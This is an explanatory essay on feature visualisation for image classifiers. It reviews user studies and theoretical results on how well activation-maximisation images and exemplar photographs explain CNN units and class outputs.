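Goh made a similar guess about open_nsfw, Yahoo's classifier for pictures unsuitable for the workplace. Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability*, discusses images that Gabriel Goh synthesised for it with the generator method DGN-AM. The least pornographic ones showed hills, streams and pleasant scenery, and Goh concluded that Yahoo had most likely used such scenes as harmless examples in training. Outsiders can't check this directly because Yahoo released the classifier without its training data, but they could put the same figure in front of a meadow and an office wall and compare the scores. The scenery may also have come from the generator, which had learned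 from ImageNet photographs.

In their DiG-IN study, Augustin and colleagues also tested real photographs and confirmed that CLIP mislabels a spoon on a wooden table as a "wooden spoon". The table seems to be a spurious feature, one that raises a class's score without being part of the object. Replacing the table in those photographs while leaving the spoon unchanged would show whether the wood causes the mistake.

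### Guessing which photograph a channel prefers

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) measured how well synthetic images help people predict a network's responses. The study tested channels in the hidden layers of Inception V1 (also called GoogLeNet), not its class outputs. In the main version of the task, participants saw nine images that activate a channel strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs also activates it strongly. The two photographs came from opposite ends of the channel's activation range, which made the task as easy as possible. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

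The reference images were either synthetic, made with the 2017 Fourier method of Olah and colleagues, or photographs from ImageNet. Ten people who knew convolutional networks chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs. Without reference images, they were close to chance. They were also more confident with photographs, and their correct answers were 3.7 seconds faster on average. In a second experiment, 23 people, 13 of them laypeople, saw the same display and chose correctly 72% of the time with synthetic images and 91% with photographs. Laypeople did about as well as experts.

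The synthetic images contain useful information, but people learn more from a few well-chosen photographs. One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage when the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations should show how a network behaves on natural images. This is a good answer if the aim is to predict what a classifier will do in use.

They also found that the synthetic images activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs. When they stopped the search once activation reached the photographs' level, the images had little contrast and hardly any meaningful features. The patterns that people find informative therefore appear only at activations far above those produced by the photographs that activate the channels most strongly.

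A photograph may not show which feature a unit responds to, as Nguyen and colleagues describe in their 2019 survey. If a picture of a bird on a branch activates a unit, the unit may be responding to the bird or to the branch. A participant who wrongly concludes that it responds to the branch will still choose the right photograph whenever birds and branches appear together. Supporters of synthetic images claim that these images isolate the feature that causes the response, but Borowski and colleagues' task could not test that claim.

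### Guessing which part of a photograph matters

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether activation-maximisation images help people predict how changes to a photograph affect a channel's activation. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates the channel and covered part of each with a grey or coloured square of 90 × 90 pixels. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. For example, someone who knows that the channel responds to birds should choose the copy in which the bird is still visible.

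The study had 323 online workers, and its two first authors also did the task as experts. Each worker saw one type of reference image:

| Reference images | Correct choices by online workers |
|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67% |
| Photographs, alone, partly blurred or mixed with synthetic images | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

Synthetic images raised accuracy by about seven percentage points, and photographs raised it just as much. The two experts scored only one to six points higher than the workers, so lack of effort doesn't explain the low scores. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is visible would have given 63% accuracy without any reference images. Workers who saw synthetic images also agreed relatively little with one another, which suggests that they interpreted the images differently.

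The most interesting claim for synthetic images is that they can show whether a channel responds to a dog's eye or to its whole face. The squares were too large to test this, since each covers about a sixth of a 224 × 224 image and would often hide both. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed squares limit how precisely the task can isolate a feature.

Both experiments tested hidden channels, so their results apply only partly to class outputs. The first task would be pointless for a class, because anyone can guess that the output for "dumbbell" prefers a photograph of a dumbbell. The second would work well: people would see two copies of a dumbbell photograph, one with the weight hidden and one with the arm hidden, and say which keeps the higher dumbbell score. A class name tells people what to look for, so they might read a class prototype more easily than an image for an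 unnamed channel. But the name could also lead them to assume that the weight matters more, without looking at the prototype. The results for hidden channels are a reason to doubt that class prototypes would help much, but they don't prove it.

### Larger and more accurate networks

Newer networks might have clearer units, since a larger network can devote more units to separate features. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this on 767 units from nine networks, using Borowski and colleagues' task with more than 1,900 participants. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Their training sets ranged from one million to 400 million images.

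People got about 80% right with photographs for all nine networks. The two vision transformers had no synthetic images, because there was no generally accepted way to make them. For each of the other seven networks, people did worse with synthetic images than with photographs. No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and people tended to do worse with synthetic images for more accurate classifiers. The visualisation method may explain part of that decline, because its designers had tuned it for GoogLeNet. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel adjusted two of its main settings for each network but kept the rest. Fel and colleagues found that the Fourier method puts too much fine detail into images for newer networks, which supports this explanation.

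The most worrying result came when the researchers made the task slightly harder for two of the networks. They replaced the most extreme test photographs with ones from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. These still activated the unit unusually strongly, since only about 12,000 photographs in a collection of 1.2 million would activate it more. Yet accuracy fell close to chance with synthetic images and fell sharply with photographs. Both kinds of reference image mainly show the extreme end of a unit's range, but most images a classifier processes produce activations outside that extreme.

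### Whether the network processes both kinds of image alike

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, looked inside the network instead of asking people, and they did test class outputs. If a synthetic cat shows what makes Inception V1 recognise cats, it should activate much the same units as photographs of cats on its way through the network. For each layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the activations for two images, which is high if the same units are the most active for both. They then put the result on a scale set by real photographs:

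$$r = \frac{s_{\text{synthetic}} - s_{\text{different}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{different}}}$$

Here $s_{\text{same}}$ is the average correlation between photographs of the same class, $s_{\text{different}}$ between photographs of different classes, and $s_{\text{synthetic}}$ between photographs of a class and synthetic images for it. Suppose these are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.32 in some layer. Then $r$ is 0.1, and in that layer synthetic images of cats are hardly more similar to photographs of cats than photographs of other classes are.

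$r$ was roughly zero in the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. The low similarity therefore continued into layers whose units are supposed to respond to parts of objects. It would matter little if it were limited to the earliest layers, which respond to edges and textures. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the synthetic images do not explain how the network processes natural ones.

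That conclusion is somewhat too strong. Any two photographs share properties that synthetic images lack, such as natural lighting and a background, and these raise the correlation even between photographs of a cat and an aeroplane. A synthetic cat might activate all the right units for paws and still score zero because it lacks these other properties. Comparing synthetic cats with photographs of aeroplanes as well would help to show whether a low score comes from missing cat features or missing photographic properties. The result does rule out the simple view that the network processes the synthetic image as it would a typical cat.

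The authors recommend the test for any new visualisation method, but they stress that passing it would not prove a method trustworthy. For example, VITAL builds its images by matching the activations of real photographs in certain layers, so it would probably do well on the test in those layers by design, even though its basic loss for classes does not use the class score.

### What a maximum says about other inputs

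Geirhos and colleagues also asked when a maximising image could, even in principle, predict a unit's response to other images. Consider two units that respond to a single number $x$ between 0 and 1:

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = x^{20}$$

Both units have their minimum of 0 at $x = 0$ and their maximum of 1 at $x = 1$, so activation maximisation gives the same picture for both. If ordinary photographs have values of $x$ between 0.4 and 0.8, the first unit's responses to them range from 0.4 to 0.8, while the second unit's never exceed 0.012. The second unit therefore barely responds to these photographs, which we could not learn from its maximum.

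Suppose a user knows the inputs that minimise and maximise a unit, and the unit's values on them. If the user guesses the midpoint of those values for every other input, no guess will be wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no method of using the two images can guarantee a smaller maximum error, because for every network there is another with the same two images on which the user's prediction will be off by at least half the range for some input. The user cannot even be sure of telling whether a response will be closer to the maximum or to the minimum.

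Knowing that the function is convex, or that it always rises with its inputs, doesn't help. Nor does knowing that it is a plain weighted sum, unless it has only one input. The reason is easy to see with two inputs. Let $d$ be 1 if a picture contains a dumbbell and $a$ be 1 if it contains an arm, and compare one classifier that computes $0.9d + 0.1a$ with another that computes $0.1d + 0.9a$:

| Picture | Score from $0.9d + 0.1a$ | Score from $0.1d + 0.9a$ |
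|---|---|---|
| Dumbbell and arm | 1 | 1 |
| Dumbbell alone | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Arm alone | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Two dumbbell classifiers could both give their highest score to a picture of a dumbbell with an arm, even if one hardly depends on the arm and the other is actually an arm detector. Nobody could distinguish them by looking at the prototype, but testing both on one photograph of a dumbbell on the floor would reveal the difference.

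These are worst cases. The theorem shows that the images come with no guarantee, not that trained networks usually behave this way, and participants in Borowski and colleagues' study predicted responses much better than chance. People also have knowledge that the theorem doesn't account for, such as what dumbbells look like and what else the network was trained to recognise. But the lack of a guarantee matters to someone who has to certify a classifier, especially because anyone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations mislead while its behaviour on photographs hardly changes. Geirhos and colleagues advise using these images to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it.

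### Realistic images without an image generator

Unrecognisable images with high scores might suggest that all realism in class prototypes comes from the prior. Experiments with adversarially robust classifiers show otherwise. Ordinary training minimises a network's average error on the training images. Robust training minimises its error on the worst small alteration of each image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L_\theta(x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

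Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $L$ is the loss, $y$ is the correct label and $\delta$ is the alteration, whose size $\varepsilon$ limits. For small $\varepsilon$, the inner maximum is about

$$L_\theta(x, y) + \varepsilon \, \|\nabla_x L_\theta(x, y)\|,$$

so robust training penalises sensitivity to individual pixels. If a faint pattern of dots distinguishes two classes, an alteration of the permitted size can erase it or swap it for the other class's pattern. The network has to rely on features that are too large to erase in this way, and these tend to be features that people can see.

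In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues maximised units in the layer before the class outputs, with no prior in the search. For an ordinary ResNet-50, the resulting images often looked meaningless or much like the starting image. For a robust ResNet-50, the images contained recognisable features, and a unit produced the same feature whether the search began from a photograph or from noise. They also checked real images, which the dumbbell study had not done, and found the same feature in the test photographs that activated the unit most strongly.

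Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, did the same with class scores and got realistic images of many ImageNet classes. Each search started from an image drawn at random from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of the class's photographs, and it could move only a limited distance from that image. The starting image therefore already had the class's typical colours and rough layout, which came from labelled photographs rather than the classifier. When Santurkar and colleagues started from hand-drawn sketches of animals instead, the search added realistic texture that the sketches lacked, so at least that detail must have come from the classifier.

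The images scored better than those of BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, on one measure of realism and worse on another. Their Inception score, which is higher for images that another network classifies confidently, was 259, compared with BigGAN's 233. Their Fréchet distance from real photographs was 36.0, far worse than BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues think the Inception score overstates the quality of their images, because an image optimised to raise one classifier's confidence tends to raise another's. The robust network classified only 45% of ImageNet photographs correctly, so realistic prototypes don't imply an accurate classifier.

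Engstrom and colleagues describe robustness as a prior on the features a network learns. A prior applied during training changes which features the classifier uses. This is an advantage over a prior applied during the image search, which can hide features the classifier uses. But the images then describe the robust network, so someone who wants to understand an ordinary network already in use learns little from them. The static that the ordinary network produces may accurately show what raises its scores.

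Robust networks can also learn spurious features. Santurkar and colleagues trained some robust networks only to tell horses from zebras. One type appears to have relied on backgrounds instead of stripes, so maximising its "zebra" score did not turn a horse into a convincing zebra. Even when synthetic images look right, people learn more from photographs. In a 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues, synthetic images helped people significantly more for a robust ResNet-50 than for an ordinary one, but photographs helped far more for both.

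### From one image to a claim about decisions

If the prototype for "dumbbell" includes an arm, that is a good reason to test whether arms affect the classification. The prototype can't show how often they do, because that depends on how the other classes score in each photograph. Suppose a dumbbell adds 10 points to the "dumbbell" score and an arm adds 2. If the strongest rival class scores 11, the network outputs "dumbbell" only when the arm is present. If the rival scores below 10 or above 12, the arm makes no difference. The prototype would look the same whether thousands of photographs fell within that range or none did.

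A prototype without arms would not show that the network ignores arms. The search ends at one peak in the score, and an arm might raise the score in many photographs without appearing at that peak. Offert recommends showing many images rather than using one to represent a network's internal state, which makes it less likely that a feature goes unnoticed. But finding arms in 90 out of 100 prototypes would show only how often the search ends at an image with arms, and would not mean that arms decide 90% of real cases.

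An engineer can get that number only from the photographs. She could collect a few hundred pictures of held dumbbells, remove the arm from each and count how many more labels change than in the control edits. The pictures whose labels change would also show in which cases the arm matters, perhaps those where the weight is small or partly hidden.
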